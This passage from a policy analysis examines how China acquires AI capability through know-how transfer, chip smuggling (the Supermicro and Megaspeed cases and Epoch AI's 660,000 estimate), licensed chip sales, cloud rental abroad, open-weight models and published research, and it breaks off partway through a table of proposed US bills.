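The most consequential claim about chipmaking know-how is a December 2025 Reuters report that a team including former ASML engineers had built a prototype extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine in Shenzhen. EUV machines print the finest circuits on chips, and only ASML sells them. According to Reuters' sources, the team finished the prototype in early 2025, and it could generate the required light but had not yet produced a working chip. The Chinese government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the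 project thought 2030 was more realistic.

The Reuters report is detailed but relies on unnamed sources, and outsiders have not been able to examine the machine. It also describes several channels at once. The project reportedly recruited retired ASML engineers of Chinese origin, some of whom worked under false names. It also reportedly bought parts of older machines second-hand and employed about 100 recent graduates to take components apart and copy them. The false names suggest that the organisers had something to hide, but hiring a retired engineer is not in itself theft. A court would need to know which secrets each engineer disclosed and what each had promised ASML.

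Going from a prototype to factory production takes a long time. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, but commercial chips made with the technology didn't arrive until 2019. A follower with experienced staff and a working example to copy should need less time. The report is therefore a reason to expect China to make its own machines sooner, but it doesn't show that China already can.

### Lawful movement is much larger

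Publicly reported espionage cases are few compared with ordinary migration. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, counted 224 publicly reported instances of Chinese espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, many of them computer intrusions rather than the work of insiders. Researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT counted more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese descent who exchanged an American affiliation for a Chinese one in 2021 alone. The first count leaves out undetected spying, and the second covers all sciences. Even so, the true number of espionage cases could be many times higher and still be smaller than the number of lawful moves.

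Most of the best Chinese AI researchers who go to the United States seem to stay. The think tank MacroPolo found that 47 percent of leading AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, and that this group made up 38 percent of leading researchers at American institutions, slightly more than Americans did. The Carnegie Endowment followed 100 top Chinese researchers working at American institutions in 2019 and found 87 still at American institutions in 2025. An American policy that pushed these people out would itself transfer a lot of know-how to China.

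China also depends less on returning researchers than it once did. A Hoover Institution study of about 200 DeepSeek authors found that more than half had never left China to study or work, and that roughly a quarter had spent time at an American institution. An assessor cannot tell from a CV what this last group learned in the United States and what they learned in China.

Publication makes an insight available to everyone at once. NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, accepted 5,290 papers for its main programme in 2025, and Google published the transformer. RAND points out that stealing the techniques for training models on human feedback would have given a thief a great advantage before they were published, and much less afterwards. The value of a stolen idea depends on how long it would otherwise have stayed secret, allowing for the chance that somebody else discovers it independently.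 An analyst who finds a Chinese model using an American technique should first look for a paper describing the technique.

### Suspicion and its costs

The US Justice Department ran the China Initiative from 2018 to 2022 to pursue economic espionage and related crimes. The programme shifted away from espionage and ended up prosecuting many academics for failing to disclose ties to China, without alleging that they had stolen anything. In December 2021 *MIT Technology Review* counted 77 cases, of which 19 included a charge under the Economic Espionage Act. Nearly 90 percent of the defendants were of Chinese heritage, and about a quarter of all defendants had been convicted. The conviction figure understates the programme's success, since some defendants were abroad and other cases were still open.

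Anming Hu, a nanotechnology expert, was the first academic to go on trial under the programme. The FBI admitted watching him for two years after he refused to spy for the American government, according to Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu*. The jury could not agree on a verdict, and the judge then acquitted him, finding no evidence that he had intended to deceive NASA about his research grants.

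Critics argue that such cases ruin innocent people and drive talent towards the country the programme was meant to hold back. In a survey of about 1,300 scientists of Chinese descent in the United States, published in 2023, 72 percent said they did not feel safe as academic researchers, though people with a grievance may have been more likely to answer. The pandemic affected decisions to leave too, so nobody can attribute all the departures to the programme. Suspicion of bias also arose in the Ding case. According to Law360's *USA v. Ding*, Judge Chhabria said in April 2025 that he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought it if another country had been involved. He later upheld the theft convictions.

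Counterintelligence officials reply that the Chinese government systematically tries to exploit foreign research, and that hidden affiliations are part of this effort even where nobody steals anything. The American Institute of Physics reported this as the department's position in 2021. Officials also cite the number of cases. California Insider's *Ex-Google engineer convicted of stealing AI infrastructure secrets for Chinese ventures* recalls that the FBI's director said in 2020 that the bureau opened a new China-related counterintelligence case about every ten hours. That comes to nearly 900 a year. But an opened case is a suspicion, and the number also rises when the bureau assigns more agents. When the department closed the programme in February 2022, it said that a review had found no evidence of bias, but it acknowledged a harmful perception of bias.

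Screening by origin would work badly even if officials are right that Beijing targets people with ties to China. Suppose one researcher in 2,000 passes secrets to a foreign state, but among those born in a particular rival state the rate is one in 200. People born there are ten times as risky as researchers overall, yet a company that distrusted all of them would be wrong about 199 out of 200. It would also miss recruits from elsewhere, including North Koreans who get remote jobs under false identities.

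Employers can instead base controls on what a person can access and what they do with it. Unusual copying of files is a better reason to investigate someone than where they were born. RAND's stricter security levels mostly follow this approach, although their travel rules and reports on relationships would burden people with family abroad more than their colleagues. Ding and Gong were both convicted after the China Initiative had closed, which suggests that the government can pursue theft without a programme named after one country.

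## Estimating how many chips are smuggled

Advanced chips are easier to count than know-how because they are physical objects. In principle, an analyst could estimate smuggling by subtracting the chips that lawful owners can account for from the number sold. Nobody outside the industry has both numbers, so analysts start from the known cases and guess how much smuggling those cases miss. The largest known case also provides the most detailed account of *diversion*, the movement of controlled goods from the declared buyer or place to a forbidden one.

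### From order to delivery

In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three men with diverting servers made by Supermicro, a Californian company that builds computers around Nvidia's chips. Yih-Shyan Liaw is one of its co-founders, Ruei-Tsang Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun was an outside broker. The Justice Department alleges that the scheme worked as follows:

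1. Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China.
2. They had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1" in the court papers, order servers from Supermicro as if for the firm's own use.
3. Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan and delivered them to Company-1 elsewhere in Southeast Asia.
4. A logistics company repacked the servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

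According to the indictment, as CFO Dive reports it, the defendants also put out thousands of "dummy" servers, which looked real but didn't work, to get past inspectors. Before a visit from the US Commerce Department, somebody loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and attached them elsewhere. An inspector who only compared serial numbers with a list would have found no discrepancy.

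The indictment says that most of the $2.5 billion worth of servers that Company-1 bought in 2024 and 2025 went to China, but the $510 million worth that it explicitly says went there covers only April and May 2025. Officials describe the quantity very differently. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one FBI official mentions "billions of dollars' worth of servers" and another "hundreds of servers". Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion bought about 80,000 chips, which would be about 10,000 servers at the usual eight chips each.

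Supermicro said in March that it was cooperating with the investigation and that the alleged conduct violated its policies. Prosecutors allege that the defendants deceived the company about where the orders were going.

### What the December indictment adds

On 8 December 2026 prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces the earlier one and adds a fourth man, Shuwei Shao, who owns and runs a Chinese electronics company. Shao allegedly financed the purchase of servers for Megaspeed, a cloud-computing company based in Singapore, and for its customers. He also allegedly coordinated the servers' shipment to China and used his own companies to hide who the buyers were. This appears to be the first time American law enforcement has officially linked Megaspeed to chip smuggling, according to *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*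 (Oreskovic, 2026).

The most specific new allegation is about evading Supermicro's compliance checks. Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026), a summary written with AI tools, says that Supermicro put a compliance hold on Megaspeed in late February 2025 and that Sun told Liaw Megaspeed couldn't pass the checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. An Associated Press report in Gulf News, *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), adds that Liaw allegedly pressed Supermicro's compliance staff to "speed up" their review of suspicious purchases.

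| Person | Alleged role | Position on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yih-Shyan Liaw | Arranged the orders from inside Supermicro | Pleaded not guilty; awaiting trial |
| Ruei-Tsang Chang | Arranged the orders from the Taiwan office | At large |
| Ting-Wei Sun | Broker and "fixer" | Pleaded guilty in October to conspiring to break export law |
| Shuwei Shao | Paid for servers and coordinated shipments | At large, and believed to be in China |

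Tom's Hardware's *Supermicro co-founder pleads not guilty to smuggling billions of dollars of Nvidia* reported that Sun first pleaded not guilty alongside Liaw and that the trial was set for 2 November. That date has passed, and no jury has yet heard the evidence. Sun's later guilty plea is strong evidence that some conspiracy existed, but it doesn't establish Liaw's part in it, the $2.5 billion figure or Megaspeed's role. The indictment alleges that Megaspeed helps divert Nvidia technology while presenting itself as a lawful cloud business, but the company isn't a defendant. Megaspeed has said that it runs a "legitimate and lawful business" and is conducting an internal investigation. The Associated Press could not establish whether Shao had a lawyer.

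The alleged ties to the Chinese military concern the buyers and the middleman, and do not establish that anyone used the chips for military work. According to the Justice Department, the US attorney in charge of the case said that some of Megaspeed's customers had "ties to the Chinese military". The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026) reports that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

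### How Epoch AI reached 660,000

In April 2026 Epoch AI estimated that smugglers had brought 660,000 *H100-equivalents* into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, and Epoch AI counts a newer B200 as about 2.5. The estimate covers only smuggled hardware that physically entered China, so it excludes licensed sales and chips that Chinese firms rent abroad.

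Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. Its *diversion count* adds up chips that allegedly left lawful supply, and its *resale count* estimates how many were on sale in China. The two totals should roughly agree, since nearly every smuggled chip has to leave lawful supply and enter the Chinese resale market.

The diversion count starts with twelve cases from 2024 and 2025, leaving out attempts that are known to have failed.

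| Alleged scheme | Chips | H100-equivalents | Share of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | 80,000 | 141,000 | 50% |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 | 111,000 | 39% |
| Ten smaller cases | 27,000 | 30,000 | 11% |
| Total | 157,000 | 282,000 | 100% |

The smallest case is a college student with six chips. As of April, the best-proven case was probably Hao Global, where a plea deal supported the belief that 1,776 chips, or 0.6 percent of the total, had reached China.

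Press reports said that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and that Nvidia had found about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The Megaspeed figure is the difference, about 50,000 chips, which could be in China or in a warehouse. Senator Cotton's office, relying on a press report, described a Malaysian data centre where American officials had found controlled chips still in their boxes. Boxed chips may be awaiting installation or shipment elsewhere, so the discovery is consistent with either explanation.

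Epoch AI then adjusts the total for three sources of error. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and between none and all of Megaspeed's missing chips. It subtracts about 20 percent for inaccurate reporting. Finally, it divides by the *detection rate*, the share of all smuggling that becomes known. Its central estimate of that rate is 25 percent.

The resale count relies on journalists who contacted sellers inside China, where selling these chips is legal. The *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors in 2024 and the *New York Times* nearly 100 shops. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers for that year, most of them selling 204 to 12,000 chips. It then adds about a fifth for chips that never pass through such sellers.

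This total depends heavily on a few very large sellers. If sales are spread between those limits in the skewed way that incomes are, the median seller moves about 1,600 chips a year, but the average is about 2,700. For 75 sellers, that is a total of 120,000 chips using the median or 200,000 using the average. The average is the right figure to use, but reporters know least about the largest sellers, which raise it most. The *Financial Times* described one, Gate of the Era, that sold about $400 million of chips in a few months of 2025.

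Epoch AI used a *Monte Carlo simulation* because every input is uncertain. A computer picks a random value for each input from its plausible range, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of results.

| | Middle estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diversion count | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Resale count | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Combined | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

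The lower end of the combined interval is higher than the lower end of either count because Epoch AI averaged random results from the two, with more weight on diversion. The average is very low only when both results are very low, which seldom happens if their errors are unrelated.

The errors in the two counts may well be related, though, because several cases appear in both and both depend on what journalists could find out. If the two counts were always too high or too low together, a weight of 60 percent on diversion would give a middle estimate of about 600,000 and an interval of roughly 200,000 to 1.9 million. The errors are probably only partly related, so the published interval looks somewhat too narrow.

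This also affects Epoch AI's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to be above 300,000. If the estimates have the usual skewed distribution, the diversion count alone would leave nearly a one-in-five chance that the total is lower, and the resale count alone about one in ten. The chance falls to about one in twenty only when the two counts are combined.

Epoch AI describes 660,000 as roughly a third of China's total computing capacity. Its figures imply that China had obtained about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by lawful import or domestic production, so smuggled chips would make up

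660,000 ÷ (660,000 + 1,200,000) ≈ 35%

The share would range from 19 percent to 57 percent across the interval. Smuggling could therefore be anything from a useful supplement to China's main source of AI computing.

### Two earlier estimates

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, estimated that around 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk used the CNAS result as a starting point to project figures for 2025. Epoch AI added the 2024 estimate and the 2025 projection together to compare the total with its own estimate.

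| Estimate | Period | Chips | H100-equivalents (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 (13,000 to 599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 (176,000 to 565,000) |
| CNAS and ChinaTalk | Both years | 378,000 | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | Both years | 466,000 | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

(The middle values of skewed estimates don't add up exactly.)

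Epoch AI's total is 47 percent higher than the other two combined. Epoch AI assumes that 23 percent more chips were smuggled. It also assumes that the average chip was 19 percent more powerful, because it thinks smugglers moved more of the newest models. Some evidence for this comes from the *Financial Times*, which found that the B200 was the most sought-after chip on the Chinese market and was widely available.

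The three estimates aren't independent, so their overlap is weak evidence that they are right. ChinaTalk built on CNAS, and Epoch AI took its assumptions about sellers in 2024 largely from CNAS. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical seller moves, all three estimates share the mistake. ChinaTalk's interval for 2025 is also oddly narrow for a projection from such an uncertain base. Its upper end is about three times its lower end, while CNAS's is 46 times its lower end.

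CNAS researchers searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips, which together implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s in December 2024. They call the data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers can exaggerate, and several may advertise the same stock. As evidence of demand, CNAS also notes that only two of 22 notable models developed solely in China, and for which the hardware was known, were trained on Chinese chips. But that doesn't distinguish smuggled chips from those bought before the controls, bought lawfully since, or rented abroad.

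The structure of the CNAS model has held up better than its inputs are likely to. It assumed two smuggling routes: shell companies that buy small lots from resellers, and real cloud providers that act as fronts, ordering directly from manufacturers and sending part of what they buy to China. Eighteen months later, prosecutors' description of Megaspeed closely matched the second route.

### The estimate in simplified form

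The following version of the diversion count is an illustration, with a single value for each input:

total = alleged chips × share that arrived ÷ detection rate

Suppose that half of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents reached China. This is close to what Epoch AI assumes, because the middle values of its ranges imply about 54 percent. With a detection rate of 25 percent,

282,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.25 = 564,000

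The total is 176,000 if the detection rate is 80 percent and 1.41 million if it is 10 percent. Epoch AI's main text gives those two rates as the limits of its range, but one of its notes puts the upper limit at 60 percent, which would raise the lowest total to 235,000. The total varies eightfold across the plausible detection rates of 10 to 80 percent, whereas doubling the share that arrived only doubles it.

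Nobody has measured the detection rate. Epoch AI chose its central value partly by comparison with the rates it cites for tax evasion (25 percent) and corporate fraud (33 percent). It argues that the rate should be higher than for drug smuggling because investigators who catch a repeat offender can also uncover that person's earlier shipments. The modest size of the enforcement effort suggests a low rate. CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, more than double what the responsible American agency spent on enforcement in a year.

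A single detection rate for all cases is also questionable. Dividing the Supermicro case by 25 percent amounts to assuming that there is three times as much similar smuggling that nobody has noticed. A scheme that moves thousands of servers involves many people, needs large payments and attracts inspectors, so it is probably easier to discover than a suitcase of chips. Suppose that 80 percent of smuggling on the scale of Supermicro and Megaspeed becomes known, but only 10 percent of the rest:

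252,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.8 + 30,000 × 0.5 ÷ 0.1 ≈ 308,000

This is little more than half of the earlier estimate from the same list of cases. The resale count is the main reason not to accept such a low figure, because it gives an estimate of about 700,000 without using a detection rate.

A newly discovered case should raise the estimate only if it is larger than the analyst would have expected to find by then. The Justice Department's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) announced a case in October, six months after Epoch AI's count. At the prices in the Supermicro case, $300 million would buy about 17,000 H100-equivalents. Adding these to the 282,000 and dividing by 25 percent again would be a mistake. If the smuggling took place before 2026, the estimate already allowed for those chips among the undiscovered ones, and finding them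 means that the detection rate has gone up.

### One scheme or two?

Supermicro and Megaspeed together make up about 89 percent of the alleged total. Epoch AI counted them as separate schemes because Megaspeed and Company-1 appeared to be different companies, and Megaspeed reportedly bought from Nvidia directly and from another server maker, Aivres. Prosecutors have since linked the two, so some chips may be counted twice. The table repeats the illustration for different amounts of overlap, still assuming that half of the chips arrive.

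| Detection rate | No overlap | Half of Megaspeed's chips overlap | All of them overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.41 million | 1.13 million | 855,000 |
| 25% | 564,000 | 453,000 | 342,000 |
| 80% | 176,000 | 142,000 | 107,000 |

Complete overlap would lower each total by 39 percent. It would lower Epoch AI's own figure less, because Epoch AI already discounts the Megaspeed case heavily and gives the resale count substantial weight. With 60 percent of the weight on diversion, removing Megaspeed entirely would cut that figure from 660,000 to roughly 560,000.

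But two linked schemes may have moved different chips. Megaspeed's 50,000 missing chips are the difference between what it imported and what Nvidia found at its sites. Servers ordered for Megaspeed in another company's name and sent straight to China would normally not appear among Megaspeed's imports, so they would not be part of that difference. The allegation about the Japanese company also supports treating Megaspeed and Company-1 as separate, because Supermicro was selling to Company-1 when Megaspeed couldn't pass its checks. The two schemes therefore probably had few chips in common, although only the serial numbers could confirm this.

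The new allegations could raise the total. If Sun placed the order for more than 1,000 servers, the servers were delivered, and each held eight B200 chips, they would add up to over 20,000 H100-equivalents. Some or all of these may be missing from Epoch AI's list, which for the Supermicro case counts only Company-1's purchases.

The indictment also makes it less likely that all of Megaspeed's missing chips have an innocent explanation, a possibility Epoch AI allowed for when the only evidence came from the press. If Epoch AI now assumed that at least half of them reached China, as it does for Supermicro, the middle value of the diversion count would rise by about 14 percent. But that assumption would go beyond the published allegations, which concern particular orders of Supermicro servers and not the 50,000 chips.

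Epoch AI published the 660,000 figure more than seven months before the December indictment, so the figure does not account for these possibilities. Anyone who cites it should give the April date and check for a later version. In a threat model, it is better to use the whole range and note that half of the alleged total depends on one case that has not yet gone to trial.

### What public records show

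C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, took a different approach, searching for individual transactions in Chinese government records, trade data from Southeast Asia and company registers. In September it reported three ways restricted Nvidia chips probably reach China.

| Pathway | What C4ADS found | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases by universities and research institutes | At least 56 chips worth $1.7 million | July 2025 to January 2026 |
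| Shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China | 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million | 2023 to 2025 |
| Companies with unclear ownership | Megaspeed's imports of $4.6 billion and owners who may have ties to China | 2022 to 2025 |

The universities' purchases are hard to spot because the chips are often a small part of a large order covering many products and suppliers, according to C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026). Most of the buyers have ties to the Chinese government and its defence industry. C4ADS says the buyers used their academic status to justify the imports.

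The three amounts in the table measure different things, so adding them would be meaningless. The $4.6 billion is everything Megaspeed reportedly imported, including the 86,000 chips that Nvidia found where they were supposed to be. Unclear ownership is a reason to investigate a company, but it isn't evidence that the company diverted anything.

The other two pathways involve very few chips. The universities paid about $30,000 per chip. At that price, the 50 shipments would have contained about 450 chips, and the two pathways together about 500, or 0.1 percent of the 466,000 in Epoch AI's estimate. C4ADS says its findings "almost certainly understate" the true volume, because it counted only chips named in the documents and so missed any that smugglers declared as something else. The study is good evidence that controlled chips reach Chinese institutions with military ties, but it doesn't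 help determine whether the total number smuggled is closer to 200,000 or 1.6 million.

### Nvidia's changing account

Nvidia knows more than anyone else about where its chips go, but it has a commercial interest in the answer. In 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and separately dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales". Both quotations come from *We're only seeing the tip of the chip-smuggling iceberg*, a CyberScoop opinion piece whose writer wants stricter enforcement.

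In June of that year, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its list of companies it would not sell to. The US Commerce Department had been investigating the company since 2024. Nvidia's decision suggests that it had more doubts about Megaspeed than its public statements conveyed, though it doesn't strictly contradict them, because a seller can drop a customer as a precaution without evidence of wrongdoing.

Huang's earlier denial covered all diversion, but his denial to the Senate Banking Committee in early December 2026 covered only one company. He said that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted its chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of whether the company and its affiliates had done so. Oreskovic reports that he also said under oath that diversion was hard for Nvidia to control because it probably came from a "customer's customer's customer", an explanation that assumes diversion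 happens.

That concession runs against Nvidia's interest, but it doesn't indicate the scale of the smuggling, and it puts the blame on others. Huang has also acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive, which is another reason to seek independent evidence about that company. The indictment doesn't name the executive or accuse her of wrongdoing, and the attorney general has said the Justice Department has no evidence that Huang broke the law.

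Huang's explanation fits the alleged Supermicro scheme, in which the chips went from Nvidia to Supermicro, then to Company-1, and then to Chinese buyers. It fits Megaspeed less well, because Megaspeed reportedly bought some chips directly from Nvidia. Nvidia's staff had also visited Megaspeed's sites and listed what they found. Nvidia could reduce the uncertainty about 39 percent of Epoch AI's alleged total by publishing how many of the missing 50,000 chips it has since located.

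## What states can obtain lawfully

Over six months, the US government cleared 879,868 Nvidia and AMD chips for sale to Chinese companies, nearly twice the 466,000 that Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in two years. The number comes from licence records released with the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), and the period from CNA's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). A threat model that counted only theft and smuggling would omit these chips, as well as the computing power Chinese companies rent abroad, the models anyone can download and published research.

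### How the chip rules changed

American chip controls set performance limits, measured mainly by *total processing performance* (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800.

The first broad controls covered only chips that were fast and could exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links between its chips and kept selling them. A year later the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2023), which runs the controls, dropped the test for link speed, so slowing the links no longer exempted a chip. Nvidia responded with the H20, a much slower chip with fast memory.

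| Date | American decision | Effect on sales to China |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence needed for fast chips with fast links | Nvidia sells versions with slower links |
| October 2023 | Licence needed for fast chips, whatever their links | Nvidia designs the H20 to stay under the limit |
| April 2025 | Licence needed for the H20 | H20 sales stop |
| July 2025 | Government says it will license the H20 | H20 sales can resume |
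| January 2026 | Case-by-case review for the H200 | Nvidia can apply to sell a much stronger chip |
| November 2026 | Licence needed for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing to Chinese companies | Renting abroad becomes much harder |

The United States reversed its ban on H20 sales to China after only three months, as Becher recounts in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. President Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that he would also allow sales of the H200.

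The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put that decision into law. BIS now reviews an application case by case if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200 qualifies, but its B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The exporter must certify that the sale won't delay American customers' orders, an independent laboratory in the United States must test samples, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Shipments to China may not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, so Nvidia can send 600,000 H200s only if it has shipped 1.2 million in the United States.

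As of December 2026, an American company may sell China an H200 or a similar chip with a licence. The US government will probably refuse a licence for anything stronger. Chips too weak to fall under the export controls need no licence.

### Beijing's limits on purchases

China has its own say over what comes in, and it has let in far fewer chips than Washington approved.

| Stage | Chips | Basis |
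|---|---|---|
| Companies applied to send | 3.4 million, Nvidia and AMD | US licence records |
| US government approved | 879,868, Nvidia and AMD | US licence records |
| Waiting in Hong Kong | About 600,000 H200s | Reuters report, November 2026 |
| Nvidia sold from late July to 25 October | About 80,000, if each cost $30,000 | Nvidia's reported sales of $2.4 billion |
| Several large internet companies each received | About 10,000 H200s | Unnamed sources cited by Reuters |

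At $30,000 each, 600,000 H200s would cost $18 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in sales that Nvidia reported, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story. Nvidia may have booked some sales in another quarter, or not yet counted the stored chips as sold. It can't have booked many earlier, because a senior Commerce official testified in mid-July that there had been "minimal exports", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Hong Kong figure therefore needs a second source. The sales figure is more consistent with the deliveries of about 10,000 chips per company.

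Beijing let in the first H200s in August, case by case, for ByteDance and Tencent. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. But the American rule from January presumes denial when a Chinese company wants to put the chips in another country. Putting them in Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions, because Hong Kong is outside the mainland and American export law treats it as part of China. That may be one reason so many chips are reportedly there.

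On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's acting chief executive, said the company was no longer shipping licensed H200-generation products to China. She didn't explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. A threat model should record how many chips arrived rather than how many the US government approved, but nobody has published delivery figures for most of the approved chips.

BIS approved 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, as are two other approved buyers, Baidu and BYD. BIS cleared some recipients' licences before the Pentagon listed them, so an approval doesn't always mean that BIS ignored a Pentagon warning. A listing is also an allegation about the company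 and doesn't establish how it uses any particular chip.

### Computing rented abroad

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it. Typically a cloud company in a third country buys the chips and keeps them in its own data centre. The customer sends code and data over the internet, pays for the time it uses and downloads the finished model.

For years American rules generally allowed companies to rent out computing power through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that export controls did not cover such services, and it confirmed that view in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Operators still had to turn away sanctioned customers and avoid knowingly supporting forbidden military uses. Since November 2023, selling an advanced chip to the overseas branch of a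 Chinese company has required a licence, according to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). A Malaysian cloud company, however, could buy the same chip without a licence and rent it to that branch.

ByteDance's reported use of about 36,000 Nvidia chips in Malaysia is the best-known case, and outsiders have little other evidence. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) asserts that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which Washington bars from China. It cites an export lawyer who says the training may have happened abroad. The article doesn't describe the signs, and training on smuggled chips inside China could presumably leave the same signs.

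The permission narrowed sharply on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the new rule. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide more than 12 million TPP to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. In H200s, that is

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

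The limit is about 330 B200s. ByteDance's chips in Malaysia would exceed the limit almost 50 times over even if they were all H200s. Data centres that had already reached the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned buyers there.

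Smaller rentals remain possible. The limit applies to one data centre or to several that work as a linked whole, so a Chinese company could try to rent 700 H200s at each of ten unconnected sites. It could use them to answer many users' questions, but they would be poorly suited to training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during training. A company could also hide its Chinese parent from the operator. The rule depends on what the parties know, so its effect will depend on how carefully data centres check their customers.

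EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026) reports that when BIS announced the rule, it did not say how much computing Chinese companies were renting. The closest thing to a public estimate is a forecast by the investment bank Jefferies, reported by Technopolis News, that the new rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. At an assumed $40,000 per chip, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million chips. The forecast may include lost sales to customers unconnected to China, so it isn't a measure of Chinese renting. But if even half of it is Chinese demand, renting is comparable in scale to smuggling.

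### Open-weight models

Nobody needs a licence to download an open-weight model. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) tried to control model weights for the first time, but only those of certain advanced closed models. The Bureau announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule, and a November 2026 rule formally removed the category, leaving American export controls with no separate category for model weights, open or closed.

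Lawfully downloading an open model gives a state much of what it would get by stealing a closed one. Its engineers can run the model without the developer seeing their requests, train it further on their own data and remove its safeguards. A single licensed server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, so it could just about run an open model with a trillion one-byte weights. Serving a whole ministry would take many more of these servers.

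How much a state gains from American open models depends on what it already has. Chinese developers publish many leading open models themselves, so American releases add less to China's capability than to that of a state with no strong laboratory. A developer also can't withdraw a published model when relations change. Chip sales are easier to reverse because Nvidia can stop shipping and the chips already sold wear out.

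### Published research

American export controls generally do not apply to information that its authors have made public. The effect on a state's capability can still be larger than that of smuggling. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 1.86 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, of which 660,000 were smuggled. To do the same work without the smuggled chips, Chinese developers would need methods that were

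1.86 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.55 times as efficient

If methods improve threefold a year, the slowest published estimate, that takes less than five months. Developers keep some of these improvements secret, so a state relying on papers alone would wait longer. American developers can use the same papers, so publication raises China's capability without necessarily narrowing the gap. Automating censorship requires only a good enough model, so the gap matters less for that than for getting ahead of other countries' network defenders.

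### The House committee's remedies

Two of the four main findings in *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* concern lawful trade, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). They are that China remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment and that it lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips. The second finding probably refers to earlier chips such as the H20, since a Commerce official testified in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026).

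The committee wants Congress to pass four bills, all aimed at least partly at lawful routes.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| MATCH Act | Seek matching limits on chipmaking equipment from allies, then close remaining gaps without them |
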